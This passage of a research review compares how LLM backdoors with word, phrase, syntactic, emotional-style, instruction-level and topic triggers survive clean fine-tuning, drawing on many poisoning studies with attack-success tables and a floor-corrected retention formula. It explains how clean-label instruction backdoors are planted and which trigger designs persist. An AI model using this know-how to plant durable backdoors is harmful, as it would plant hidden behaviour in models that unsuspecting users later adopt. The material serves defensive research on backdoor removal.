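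After fine-tuning, mean ASR fell from 99.5% to 69.3% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 65.4% on Qwen3-4B. The payload appeared on fewer than 1% of untriggered prompts, so the backdoor accounted for almost all of the remaining ASR. The standard deviation across the six attacks was 42 points on Gemma and 45 on Qwen. Because ASR cannot exceed 100%, a spread this wide means that some backdoors survived almost intact while others mostly disappeared, and the averages describe hardly any of them.

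Kim and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning shifted the models' predictions on ordinary prompts, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. Plain fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.54 per token on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, against 0.03 and 0.11 for the weight edit they propose. The edit removed far more of the backdoor, with a mean ASR of 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, but it requires knowing the trigger. Khilar's models may have kept their backdoors because fine-tuning barely changed them, but it changed Kim's models considerably and most of their backdoors still worked.

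The averages pool the word and phrase triggers, so they do not show which one fine-tuning removed more easily. For the code payload on Qwen3, none of the four baseline defences brought ASR below 74% with the word trigger, while the best of them brought it down to 33% with the phrase trigger. This one result hints that the shorter trigger was harder to remove, if the difference is due to the triggers.

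Kim and colleagues also tried unlearning with a known trigger, using Alpaca prompts. This reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the code backdoors stayed between 84% and 91.5% on both models. The code backdoors operated on requests to write code, and learning to ignore the trigger in general instructions evidently did not carry over to those requests. Training without the trigger should be even less likely to remove a backdoor when its prompts come from the wrong domain.

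*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger amount of clean text. The researchers put eight backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B at once through 50 steps of further pre-training on educational web pages, with each trigger in 1% of the texts. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and the payloads included continuing the text in French, writing only in capitals and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they then trained the model for 20 more steps on clean pages, or about 84 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step). This did not change the backdoors' ASR.

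Bouger and colleagues repeated the control's 20 steps with a trigger added to 1% of the pages, followed by the page's normal continuation. This suppressed the backdoor with that trigger. Twenty steps were therefore enough to remove a three-word backdoor from this model, and the control run failed because its data lacked the trigger. Some of the runs with triggers also suppressed backdoors whose triggers were absent from the data. For example, teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French. All eight triggers had the same three-word form, and the researchers accept that the model may partly have learned to ignore that form.

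### Training length, data and model size

Clean fine-tuning removed Cui and colleagues' backdoors but not Khilar's, and a single setting may not explain why. The table lists the word and phrase results by model size.

| Source | Model | Trigger | Clean training | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | SmolLM2, 0.36 billion | Two-word phrases | One pass, same task | 100% to 99% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3 rare tokens | Film reviews, same task | 100% to 70% |
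| Cui and colleagues | LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | 15 rare tokens | Film reviews, same task | 87% to 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10 rare tokens | Film reviews, same task | 46% to 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3, 4 billion | Word and phrase, averaged | General instructions | 99.5% to 69.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Word and phrase, averaged | General instructions | 99.1% to 65.4% |
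| *Backdoor Collapse* | Mistral, 7 billion | "cf" | Clean examples, same task | 90.2% to 1.6% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | "cf" | Clean examples, same task | 98.0% to 86.0% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Llama-3, 8 billion | "cf" | Clean examples, same task | 88.4% to 78.6% |
| Bouger and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Three unusual words | 84 million tokens of web text | No change |

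Model size does not explain which backdoors survive. Survival is high for the smallest models in the table, collapses at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and is high again for most of the larger models, with Mistral as a clear exception. In the Qwen2.5 family, retention is 0.70 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0 at 1.5 billion and 0.88 at 7 billion. The triggers and payloads differ between those three models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no support to the idea that backdoors are either harder or easier to remove from bigger models. Li and colleagues tested several attacks under common conditions and likewise found that how well an attack works depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with scale, though they were studying attacks in general and not survival after clean fine-tuning.

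The kind of fine-tuning data does not explain the differences in results either. Khilar, Cui and colleagues, and *Backdoor Collapse* all trained on the backdoor's own task, which should work best, yet their results range from complete removal to almost none. Bouger and colleagues trained on clean web pages of the same kind they had planted their triggers in, and this had no effect. Kim and colleagues used general instructions, and their average results fell in between.

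The effect of training length is the hardest to judge. *Backdoor Collapse* does not state how many clean examples or steps it used, and that information would be most useful for interpreting its nine figures. Khilar's single pass over a set of questions was short. A full pass over the film reviews that Cui and colleagues drew on, about 67,000 sentences and phrases, would be far longer, and longer training may well be part of why their backdoors vanished. Bouger and colleagues used 84 million tokens, but in only twenty steps. Each step changes the weights once, however much text it uses, so twenty steps can change them only a limited amount, and their control does not show what several hundred steps would do. In the Llama2-7b test with the trigger "Current year 2023", ASR stayed above 99.9% after training on 10,000 clean examples from the same instruction collection, so a longer run than Khilar's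 can also fail to remove a backdoor.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, the triggers and clean fine-tuning are meant to be the same for every model, yet the word trigger's retention ranges from 0.02 to 0.89. The payload also matters. The same phrase on Qwen2.5 fell to 7.7% when the researchers attached it to a different payload. A retention figure for "cf" or "Current year 2024" therefore applies to a particular combination of model, payload and training, rather than to the trigger alone.

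### What a longer trigger adds

Across these studies, the number of tokens in a trigger predicts very little about whether it survives clean fine-tuning. Triggers of 10 and 15 rare tokens almost vanished, while Khilar's phrases of about four tokens survived, as did the two letters "cf" on two models out of three. The main evidence that longer triggers survive better is the Shakespeare passage, which kept more than 97% of its strength on every model fine-tuned in *Backdoor Collapse*. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) also found that longer triggers survived safety training better than short ones, but the triggers it compared differed in more than length.

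Work by Cao and colleagues also helps show whether the backdoor requires the whole passage or only a few rare words in it, such as "alligator stuff'd". They used the same passage to trigger compliance with harmful requests in Llama-2-7b-chat, then deleted words from it at random when testing the model. ASR was 96.3% with the whole passage, 86.7% with a quarter of the words missing, 63.3% with half missing, 8.3% with three quarters missing and 0% without the trigger. They also split the passage into six pieces and tested each one alone. No piece had an ASR above 6.7%, and the one containing "alligator" had an ASR of 5%.

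So the backdoor in that model needed a good part of the passage, not just one unusual phrase, which makes the passage a distributed trigger for that model at least. *Backdoor Collapse* tested only whole triggers, so the passage may have worked differently in its Mistral, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. If it worked the same way, it differed from "cf" in two respects, because it was longer and no single part of it was enough to set off the payload. Separating the effects of these differences would take a second passage of the same length that contains one word sufficient to set off the payload, with both backdoors trained to the same L_trig before clean fine-tuning.

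## Do grammatical and stylistic triggers survive longer than words?

Grammatical and stylistic triggers have no fixed words, unlike the passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. If spreading a trigger over a whole sentence or text makes a backdoor harder to remove, these triggers should outlast single words. Attackers have often assumed the opposite. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) notes that those who poison a model before its release rarely use such inconspicuous triggers, because later fine-tuning makes the model forget them.

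### One sentence with three triggers

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the example sentence "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match." A rare-word attack inserts the token "bb" before "watch". Hidden Killer changes the sentence to "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited." A stylistic attack might rewrite the original in biblical style as "And thy heart shall leap whensoever thou beholdest a match of tennis."

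Qi and colleagues introduced both attacks in 2021, the grammatical one in *Hidden Killer* and the stylistic one in *Mind the Style of Text!*. They designed the grammatical attack to be hard to detect, since a defender can search for words that look out of place in a sentence, such as a stray "bb". As a defence, they proposed paraphrasing every input before the model processes it, for example by translating it into another language and back.

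The syntactic trigger was hard to detect, as intended. *Fine-mixing* (2022), which introduced the weight-blending repair that *Backdoor Collapse* later tested, tried three defences that look for and delete suspicious words. With each one, the syntactic backdoor in BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, still had an ASR of at least 93%. But fine-tuning may be able to remove a backdoor even when its trigger is hard to detect.

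### The measurement floor

Even a classifier with no backdoor sometimes gives triggered inputs the attacker's label by mistake. Removing a backdoor cannot be expected to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below the rate of these mistakes.

For a rare-word trigger, the floor is close to the model's ordinary error rate, because adding "bb" to a review hardly changes its meaning. Rewriting a whole sentence can change it considerably. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to rewrite the sentence "I enjoy skiing every winter". The Hidden Killer template turns this into "If you rewrite the sentence, we enjoy skiing every winter", which is no longer a request.

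*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* trained five kinds of model, from DistilBERT to LLaMA-2 7B, on clean data only and tested them on triggered inputs with the original labels. The models got 88% to 96% of the inputs right when the trigger was a word or phrase, but only 74% to 81% when it was the grammatical template. None of these models had a backdoor, so the extra errors came from rewriting the inputs to fit the template.

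On the SST-2 film reviews, the clean LLaMA-2 scored 96.1% with the word trigger and 79.0% with the syntactic one. If its errors fall equally on positive and negative reviews, the floor is about 4% for the word trigger and 21% for the syntactic trigger. The accuracies do not show how the errors divide, so the true floors could be higher or lower. With four labels instead of two, the floor is usually lower, because a wrong answer need not be the attacker's label.

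The correction follows from a simple model. Suppose the backdoor controls a share b of the triggered inputs, and on the rest the model behaves like a clean one, giving the attacker's label at the floor rate f. Then

ASR = b + (1 − b)f, so b = (ASR − f) ÷ (1 − f).

Retention should compare b after fine-tuning with b before it. The term 1 − f cancels, which leaves

corrected retention = (ASR after − f) ÷ (ASR before − f).

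If a backdoor's ASR falls from 98% to 25%, its uncorrected retention is 0.25 ÷ 0.98, or 0.26. If the trigger is syntactic and the floor is 21%, corrected retention is 4 ÷ 77, or 0.05. If the trigger is a word and the floor is 4%, it is 21 ÷ 94, or 0.22. After the same fall in ASR, the syntactic backdoor is almost gone, but more than a fifth of the word backdoor remains. The formula assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the floor, so small differences in corrected retention are unreliable.

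The attack success rate (ASR) of a clean model also varies widely between tasks. In one set of experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a clean BERT had an ASR of 4.2% on spam detection, 42.2% on film reviews and 72.7% on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. An ASR of 75% would therefore be strong evidence of a backdoor in the spam detector but almost no evidence of one in the model that compares sentences.

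Heavy rewriting rarely raises a clean model's attack success rate (ASR) when the payload is a fixed sentence, because a clean model is unlikely to produce that sentence. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to add an invitation to click a link whenever a question was in biblical style. ASR was at least 99.0% on each of four question-answering datasets. When their filter removed all the poisoned examples before training, ASR was 0.00% on all four. The biblical rewriting was just as heavy in both cases, so the style alone did not make the model add the invitation.

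### Grammar against words and fixed sentences

*Fine-mixing* made the oldest of these comparisons, fine-tuning backdoored BERT models on 64 clean examples. Across three review datasets, the average ASR for word and sentence triggers stayed at 99.99% or higher. The closest test of the syntactic trigger also set some of the weights to zero before fine-tuning. ASR fell from 97.5% to 96.6%, while the same treatment left the word and sentence triggers at 100%. This experiment cannot rank the triggers, because 64 examples were evidently too few to remove any of the backdoors.

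The blending repair in the same paper removed most of the backdoors. It left most of the word triggers at about 14% and the syntactic trigger at 22.1%. Despite that higher figure, the syntactic backdoor had probably gone completely. A clean BERT got only 74.8% of syntactically rewritten film reviews right in the *Trigger-Invariant* experiments, which suggests a floor of about 25%.

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) offers a better test, on larger models. The researchers poisoned versions of LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 and fine-tuned them on clean data with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The word trigger was "mn", the sentence trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and the syntactic trigger was the Hidden Killer template. These are the ASRs after clean fine-tuning:

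| Clean data | Trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Word | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Syntactic | 17.3% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| Product reviews (CR) | Word | 100% | 100% | 86.1% |
| Product reviews (CR) | Sentence | 99.8% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews (CR) | Syntactic | 21.3% | 17.3% | 22.3% |
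| News topics (AG's News) | Word | 83.6% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| News topics (AG's News) | Sentence | 90.7% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| News topics (AG's News) | Syntactic | 94.8% | 95.2% | 77.6% |

The syntactic trigger did far worse than the word trigger on both kinds of review. Its ASR of 17% to 25% is about what a clean model would produce through errors, so there may have been no working backdoor left in any of the six models. The results of the paper's own repair on film reviews support this reading. The repair lowered the word trigger's ASR to between 2% and 7%, but the syntactic trigger's only to between 14% and 17%, as one would expect if most of what remained was ordinary error.

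On news topics, the syntactic backdoor survived. Clean models in the *Trigger-Invariant* experiments labelled 78% to 81% of rewritten news items correctly, so errors caused by the rewriting alone cannot explain ASRs of 78% to 95%. But the syntactic trigger had a higher ASR than the word trigger only on LLaMA3. Its ASR was slightly lower on Vicuna and 21 points lower on Qwen2.5.

These tables do not give ASR before clean fine-tuning, so the results on reviews could mean either that fine-tuning removed the syntactic backdoor or that it never worked on those reviews. The attackers had poisoned the models on other datasets, IMDB for the film reviews and MR for the product reviews. A model that learned the template on long IMDB reviews might not react to it in the short sentences of SST-2, whereas "mn" looks the same in both. Either way, if a user had downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it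 on reviews, the word backdoor would have worked afterward and the syntactic one would not.

The researchers argue that LoRA changes too few weights for a model to forget its backdoor. That fits the results for word and sentence triggers. But if the syntactic backdoor did work on reviews at first, LoRA removed it while changing just as few weights, so the number of trainable weights can't be the whole explanation.

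### Syntactic triggers planted before the task

*SynGhost* examines a different situation, in which the attacker poisons a general-purpose model and the user later trains it for a task the attacker did not choose. Cheng and colleagues designed their backdoor to survive this later training, so their results do not show how durable an ordinary syntactic trigger is, but their comparison with earlier attacks is still useful.

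*SynGhost* fine-tuned BERT on 17 tasks and measured a mean ASR of at least 85% on every one. Three earlier attacks that used rare words or symbols passed 80% on only 3, 6 and 11 of the 17 tasks. The difference may not be due to syntax alone, because the attacks also differ in how they plant the backdoor, and *SynGhost* uses a training method built for durability. The test also favours a high ASR, because the researchers mostly fine-tuned only the middle and upper layers and picked each trigger's target label after fine-tuning, by checking which label it produced most often.

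With LoRA, the gap was much smaller. The syntactic backdoor averaged 98% over six tasks, compared with 94% for the best earlier attack, which did better on two of them. Cheng and colleagues also tried larger models, up to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and found ASRs of 94% to 100% on two tasks. Those figures are for the most successful of the five templates in each model, so they do not show how well a typical template works.

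Another experiment planted backdoors using IMDB film reviews and then fine-tuned the models on other datasets. When the new data were also film reviews, two word-trigger attacks kept an ASR of 100%, against 87.9% for the syntactic one. Adjusting for the 42.2% floor lowers the syntactic figure further, to b = (87.9 − 42.2) ÷ (100 − 42.2) = 0.79. Changing the task to news topics reversed the order, with the two word backdoors falling to 0.7% and 4.5% while the syntactic one reached 99.7%.

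This is the opposite of what happened in the weak-to-strong experiments, where word triggers carried over to new reviews and grammatical triggers did not. The results probably differ because the attackers trained their models differently. *SynGhost* taught the model to distinguish five templates from one another and from ordinary text before it was given any task, whereas the plain attack only linked one template to one label.

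It is also unclear how much the learned trigger depends on grammar. On a film review that began with "when", Cheng and colleagues found that their backdoored BERT attended most to that first word and the punctuation, and little to words such as "bad" and "boring". Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's answer, but if the model relies on an opening "when" and a comma, its trigger is closer to two tokens than to a sentence structure.

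### Emotional style in 7-billion-parameter models

Direct comparisons of trigger types on models above 1 billion parameters are hard to find, especially ones that include a stylistic trigger. Liu and colleagues provide one, with an emotional tone, such as anger or impatience, as the stylistic trigger. The tone doesn't change the requested task. They compared it with word, phrase and syntactic triggers, each in 1% of the training data, and kept the other training settings fixed.

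For instruction-following, the payload was a fixed sentence about humanity and artificial intelligence, so the floor is essentially zero. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for four passes over clean instructions that they had held back. They ran a similar test with news topics, where the payload was the label "Sports". The table gives ASR before and after clean fine-tuning:

| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, instructions | Vicuna 7B, instructions | Llama 2 7B, news topics |
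|---|---|---|---|
| "mn" | 1.00% to 0% | 0.05% to 0% | 88.65% to 88.10% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 99.15% to 80.85% | 98.60% to 75.10% | 100% to 100% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.05% to 61.35% | 98.75% to 59.55% | 100% to 100% |
| "instantly" and "frankly" together | 89.95% to 74.25% | 85.90% to 69.60% | 96.70% to 71.25% |
| Syntactic, "static" version | 99.05% to 0.55% | 99.20% to 85.00% | 99.30% to 99.70% |
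| Syntactic, "dynamic" version | 98.75% to 85.45% | 98.05% to 87.25% | 99.35% to 4.25% |
| Emotional style | 99.55% to 94.10% | 99.30% to 90.40% | 100% to 99.95% |

The emotional style survived best on both instruction-following models, with retention of 0.95 on Llama 2 and 0.91 on Vicuna. Retention for the two phrases ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. All three triggers started above 98%, so their measured starting strength does not explain the gap.

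The instruction results can't be used to judge single words, because neither model learned the "mn" backdoor. On news topics, where the two kinds of trigger can be compared, "mn" kept 99% of its strength, and the emotional style and both phrases kept practically all of theirs.

The syntactic results are the strangest in the table, because the static and dynamic versions use the same grammatical template but survived different clean data on Llama 2. Fine-tuning on clean instructions almost eliminated the static version and left the dynamic version at 85%, while clean news items left the static version intact and almost eliminated the dynamic one. On Vicuna, both versions survived. The average similarity between the Llama 2 model's responses and the payload also fell from 99.5% to 48.0%, so the static version's collapse on instructions is not an artefact of the cut-off that Liu and colleagues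 use to count a response as the payload. The final similarity is close to the roughly 46% in the Vicuna model that never learned the "mn" backdoor.

The two versions may really respond differently to different data, or a syntactic backdoor may survive in some training runs and not others.

Liu and colleagues repeated their emotional-style attack with three random seeds before clean fine-tuning, but the table gives only one figure for each cleaned model. If one template can end at either 0.55% or 85%, a single run is weak evidence for the emotional style's lead of 3 to 9 points over the dynamic syntactic trigger. The emotional style's lead of 13 to 33 points over the phrases is more convincing, especially because it appears on both models.

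Before any clean fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues also tested which features of emotional text activated the backdoor. When they added surface signs of emotion to neutral requests, mean ASR over four models was 3.4% for capital letters, 5.8% for repeated punctuation, 31.0% for emoji and 45.3% for all of them together, compared with 98.4% for the full emotional rewrite. Removing those signs from emotional requests lowered ASR only to 93.1%. In a separate test, rewriting emotional requests in a neutral tone lowered ASR to 0%.

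No single surface feature therefore accounts for the trigger, so it is a better candidate for a distributed trigger than the grammatical template is. But the tests that removed capitals, punctuation and emoji did not change the wording, and several of the published examples contain swearing or phrases such as "listen here". The model could have learned a broad set of angry and excited words instead of a tone. Testing it on emotional requests that avoid such words would help show which it learned.

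A result for emotion may not hold for biblical or poetic prose, or for the formal requests that Huang and colleagues used as triggers for agents. Zhao and colleagues did not test clean fine-tuning, but they found that biblical style had the highest ASR of their four triggers on all four datasets before any defence. On one dataset, it reached 99.0%, against 84.6% for rare words and 49.8% for a fixed sentence. This complicates comparisons between biblical style and words, because if the biblical backdoor outlasted the others under clean fine-tuning, its higher initial ASR could be the reason.

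Stylistic and syntactic triggers do not necessarily respond alike to the same defense, so grouping them as "abstract" triggers can hide differences. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* compares six ways of choosing which attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, to remove from a backdoored model. Gradient-based selection worked best against the syntactic trigger, while methods based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty did better against stylistic triggers.

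## Do instruction-level triggers survive further instruction tuning?

An instruction-level trigger leaves the text that the model is meant to judge unchanged, whereas an attacker who uses biblical prose as a trigger has to rewrite that text. The usual evidence that instruction-level backdoors survive later training comes from *Instructions as Backdoors* (2024), in which Xu, Ma and colleagues poisoned FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions on dozens of datasets. Virtual prompt injection is different because its trigger is a topic.

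### Changing only the instruction

The attacker first needs a replacement instruction. Xu and colleagues obtained one by showing ChatGPT examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked negative, and asking what instruction would produce those answers. Li and colleagues note in their survey that this requires no gradient information, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim model's weights.

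The attacker then picks a few training examples that already have the target label, such as positive reviews if the target is "positive", and replaces their usual instruction with the new one. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the reviews and labels don't change, so anyone who checks the data will find the labels correct. After training, the model calls a negative review positive when the attacker pairs it with the same instruction. Poisoning 1% of the examples was enough to cause this.

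ChatGPT wrote the instruction to explain wrong answers. Because FLAN-T5 follows instructions well, this instruction may push even an unpoisoned model towards those answers. The baseline for this kind of trigger is therefore how often a clean model gives the target label under the same instruction, which could be higher than the ordinary error rate.

### Three more datasets

To test persistence, Xu and colleagues poisoned the model on one classification task, then tuned it further on each of three other datasets in separate runs. They measured ASR on the original task before and after. The table gives the range over the three runs for film reviews (SST-2) and for the emotions expressed in tweets:

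| Poisoned task | ASR before | ASR after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | 78.9% to 98.5% | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Tweet emotions | 88.5% | 73.9% to 84.7% | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The backdoor kept at least 79% of its strength in all six runs. In the film-review runs, which shared the same poisoned task and kind of attack, one later fine-tuning dataset removed about a fifth of the backdoor and another removed almost none. The choice of later data can therefore change the result by almost 20 points, as much as many of the differences that people attribute to trigger type.

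All of the later datasets were also for other tasks. A model poisoned on film reviews was not then trained on clean film reviews with their usual instruction, which would have been the training closest to the poisoned data. The experiment therefore represents a user who downloads a sentiment model and adapts it to another task, rather than one who suspects the sentiment task and retrains on clean examples of it.

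One of the other defences in the study, SEAM, did remove the backdoor. It trains the model on randomly labelled examples so that it forgets what it has learned. The random labels contradict the associations the user wants as well as the attacker's, and the model lost accuracy. SEAM isn't clean fine-tuning, because the labels are wrong, but it shows that training without the trigger can remove the backdoor if it disturbs the model enough. Xu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, and correct worked examples in the prompt, might weaken these backdoors to some degree.

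### Do models simply remember instructions?

Xu and colleagues attribute the persistence to instruction-tuned models' ability to learn thousands of instructions and pick up new ones without forgetting the old. If the poisoned instruction is one of these, later tuning should not remove it.

It is plausible that FLAN-T5 retains the backdoor because it retains the tasks it was trained on, but this explanation isn't specific to backdoors or to instructions as triggers. Retaining what an instruction asks for is also different from retaining a false association between that instruction and one label. A fairer test would be to teach the model a harmless but unusual instruction with the same number of examples, then check whether it and the backdoor fade at the same rate. If retaining the training tasks protects whatever the model learned along with them, a strange word inside an ordinary instruction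 might last as long as a replacement instruction.

The truncation test in the same study raises another doubt. The poisoned instruction still worked as a trigger when the researchers cut it to about a tenth of its length. They take this as a sign that the attack is robust, which is true from an attacker's point of view. But it also means that the trigger is not distributed across the instruction in any strong sense. The model may have learned only a few of the instruction's words, in which case the backdoor is closer to a lexical one than its name suggests.

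If all the clean training examples carry the usual instruction, a model could also learn to identify the poisoned ones by the absence of that instruction. A fragment of the poisoned instruction would then trigger the payload, but so would a fragment of any other instruction. Testing an unrelated instruction cut to the same length would show whether the model is responding to the poisoned instruction or to the absence of the usual one.

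Ordinary phrases do not always work this well when shortened. Raghuram and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-small on film and restaurant reviews with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and then removed one word at a time. On full-length film reviews, ASR fell from 100% to 46.5% without "opinion" and to 24.2% without "honest". On the short SST-2 reviews, it was 90.7% without "opinion" and 64.5% without "honest". A four-word phrase missing one word can therefore do worse than a tenth of an instruction, though how much worse depends on the surrounding text.

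### The missing word control

Showing that instruction-level triggers survive better than word triggers requires a word backdoor in the same model, put through the same later training. The continual-learning results include no such control. The researchers' existing word backdoors would not have made a useful one, because word triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only 5.1% on SST-2. That is no better than ordinary misclassification, since the unpoisoned FLAN-T5-small models that Raghuram and colleagues trained on SST-2 labeled 7% to 10% of negative reviews containing a trigger word or phrase as positive.

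Word triggers fail here because the labels are correct. A positive review labelled "positive" already contains words such as "wonderful", so the model can predict the label without the trigger. If the attacker mislabels a negative review, only the trigger accounts for the label, and the model has to rely on it.

When Raghuram and colleagues kept the correct labels and used the single word "Seriously" as the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) on the training reviews was 10.0% with 1% of the positive examples poisoned, 49.9% with 3% and 90.9% with 5%. At the same poisoning rates, ASR for "Xylophone", which did not otherwise occur in the data, was 2.2%, 7.2% and 81.4%. With false labels, about 17 poisoned reviews were enough for the phrase "Tell me seriously." to reach 100% ASR on SST-2.

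A comparison at a 1% poisoning rate shows that instruction triggers are much easier to plant with correct labels than word triggers. It cannot show whether they are harder to remove, because the word triggers did not produce a backdoor at that rate. A word control was feasible at a higher poisoning rate, but that would have changed a second variable. The attack success rate before further tuning is also a confound for every kind of trigger.

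### A phrase beside the instruction

The closest substitute for the missing control is another experiment by Raghuram and colleagues. They planted "tell me seriously" in FLAN-T5 using correctly labelled SST-2 reviews, which gave it almost the same starting ASR as the poisoned instruction. They then ran five passes over clean reviews from Yelp, which are mostly of restaurants, or over clean product reviews from Amazon. These are the ASRs on SST-2:

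| Model | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (80 million parameters) | 20,000 Yelp reviews | 99.2% | 86.4% | 0.87 |
| Small | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 99.2% | 72.4% | 0.73 |
| Small | 100,000 Yelp reviews | 99.2% | 52.9% | 0.53 |
| Large (780 million parameters) | 20,000 Yelp reviews | 99.6% | 65.1% | 0.65 |
| Large | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 99.6% | 58.6% | 0.59 |

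Retention for the added phrase is mostly lower than the 0.79 to 0.99 for the poisoned instruction. This is the best evidence from these two studies that replacing an instruction gives a more durable backdoor than adding a phrase, but it is weak. The phrase had to survive clean training on its own task, sentiment, with different kinds of review, whereas the instruction only had to survive training on other tasks. The poisoning rates also differed, at 5% and 1%. Five times as much Yelp data cut the phrase's retention from 0.87 to 0.53, so the amount of later training alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the studies.

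The phrase is also an atypical lexical trigger. It came at the end of the review, directly before the question "Is this review positive or negative?", and it reads like part of a request. A model might handle it much like an instruction.

Raghuram and colleagues' results differ less from those of the FLAN-T5 study, which found further tuning ineffective, than their own comparison suggests. Before clean fine-tuning, the phrase also worked on datasets that the attacker had not poisoned, with an ASR of 72.9% on full-length film reviews from IMDB and 85.0% on Yelp. After training on 20,000 Yelp reviews, these rates fell to 13.2% and 11.1%, while ASR on SST-2 was still 86.4%. The researchers therefore claim that clean fine-tuning stops the backdoor from transferring to other datasets but does not remove it.

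A user who tested only on Yelp would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. Xu and colleagues tested persistence on the poisoned dataset, which is also where the phrase lasted longest. They found that instruction backdoors transfer to 15 text-generation datasets without further training. It would be useful to know whether that transfer also disappears before the backdoor does on the poisoned dataset.

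### Newer models

More recent work has not filled the gap. Cui and colleagues cite the persistence of instruction-level backdoors as a starting point, but they planted only token triggers, not replacement instructions. Their rare-token backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B still worked 70% of the time after cleanup, but less than 30% of the time after further training on programming, mathematics and more film reviews.

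Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, do include a word trigger as a control. They poisoned 20% of the Alpaca instruction collection and trained Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on it, with either insults or refusals as the payload. Three of their four triggers are familiar: the token "cf", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." and the Hidden Killer template. The fourth is GPT-4o's writing style, which they add by having GPT-4o rewrite the whole instruction. For example, a question about the average speed of a car that travels 120 miles in 2 hours becomes a command to "calculate the average speed", and "in 2 hours" becomes "in a duration of 2 hours".

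The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on clean Alpaca examples, using only 128 of them for up to five passes. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions. The table gives ASR before and after:

| Trigger | Llama2, insults | Qwen3, insults | Llama2, refusals | Qwen3, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 83.5% to 80.3% | 48.6% to 30.7% | 87.6% to 87.6% | 42.2% to 16.1% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% to 91.3% | 82.1% to 69.3% | 86.7% to 85.8% | 85.8% to 83.0% |
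| Hidden Killer template | 96.3% to 94.5% | 87.6% to 79.8% | 87.2% to 86.9% | 88.5% to 87.2% |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5% to 1.8% | 60.6% to 7.3% | 87.0% to 50.5% | 35.8% to 1.4% |

On Llama2 with insults, the "cf" trigger and the GPT-4o style trigger started at the same ASR. After further instruction tuning, "cf" kept 96% of its ASR, while the instructions rewritten in GPT-4o's style kept 2%. GPT-4o's style had the lowest retention in all four columns, contrary to the common belief that abstract triggers last longer. The Hidden Killer template also changes the whole instruction, yet it kept at least 91% of its ASR in every column, so changing the whole instruction evidently does not determine whether a trigger lasts.

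These results don't refute the FLAN-T5 findings, which concern fixed replacement instructions. The trigger here is a style that appears in thousands of differently worded instructions, so this report classifies it as a stylistic trigger even though it is part of the instruction.

The models' behaviour on untriggered instructions suggests why this backdoor was so easy to remove. After being poisoned to refuse instructions written in GPT-4o's style, Llama2 answered only 16.5% of ordinary instructions properly, against 57.8% for a model trained on clean data. It probably could not reliably distinguish GPT-4o's wording from other wording, so it refused ordinary requests too. If so, clean examples penalise the refusals directly, even without the trigger, because the model also refuses the kinds of requests they contain.

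The Qwen3 models with refusal backdoors fit this account. When the trigger was GPT-4o's style, the share of ordinary instructions answered properly rose from 58.3% to 89.9% during clean fine-tuning, and the backdoor almost vanished. With "cf", the share rose from 70.2% to 85.3%, and the backdoor lost more than half its strength. With the fixed sentence, the share barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.4%, and the backdoor barely weakened. Kim and Lee did not count how often untriggered instructions produced refusals, so the accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of leakage. A fixed replacement instruction should leak less than a style because its exact wording is easy to recognise, which would leave less for clean examples to correct.

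## Do topic and situation triggers survive benign training and safety training?

A topic or situation can in principle trigger a backdoor through any wording, whereas GPT-4o's style and a fixed replacement instruction are both visible in a prompt's wording. If abstraction makes backdoors durable, topic and situation triggers should last longest. There is less evidence on this than there seems to be, because some of the best-known experiments used fixed phrases to stand for a topic or a year, and others did not test clean fine-tuning.

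### The year and the deployment tag

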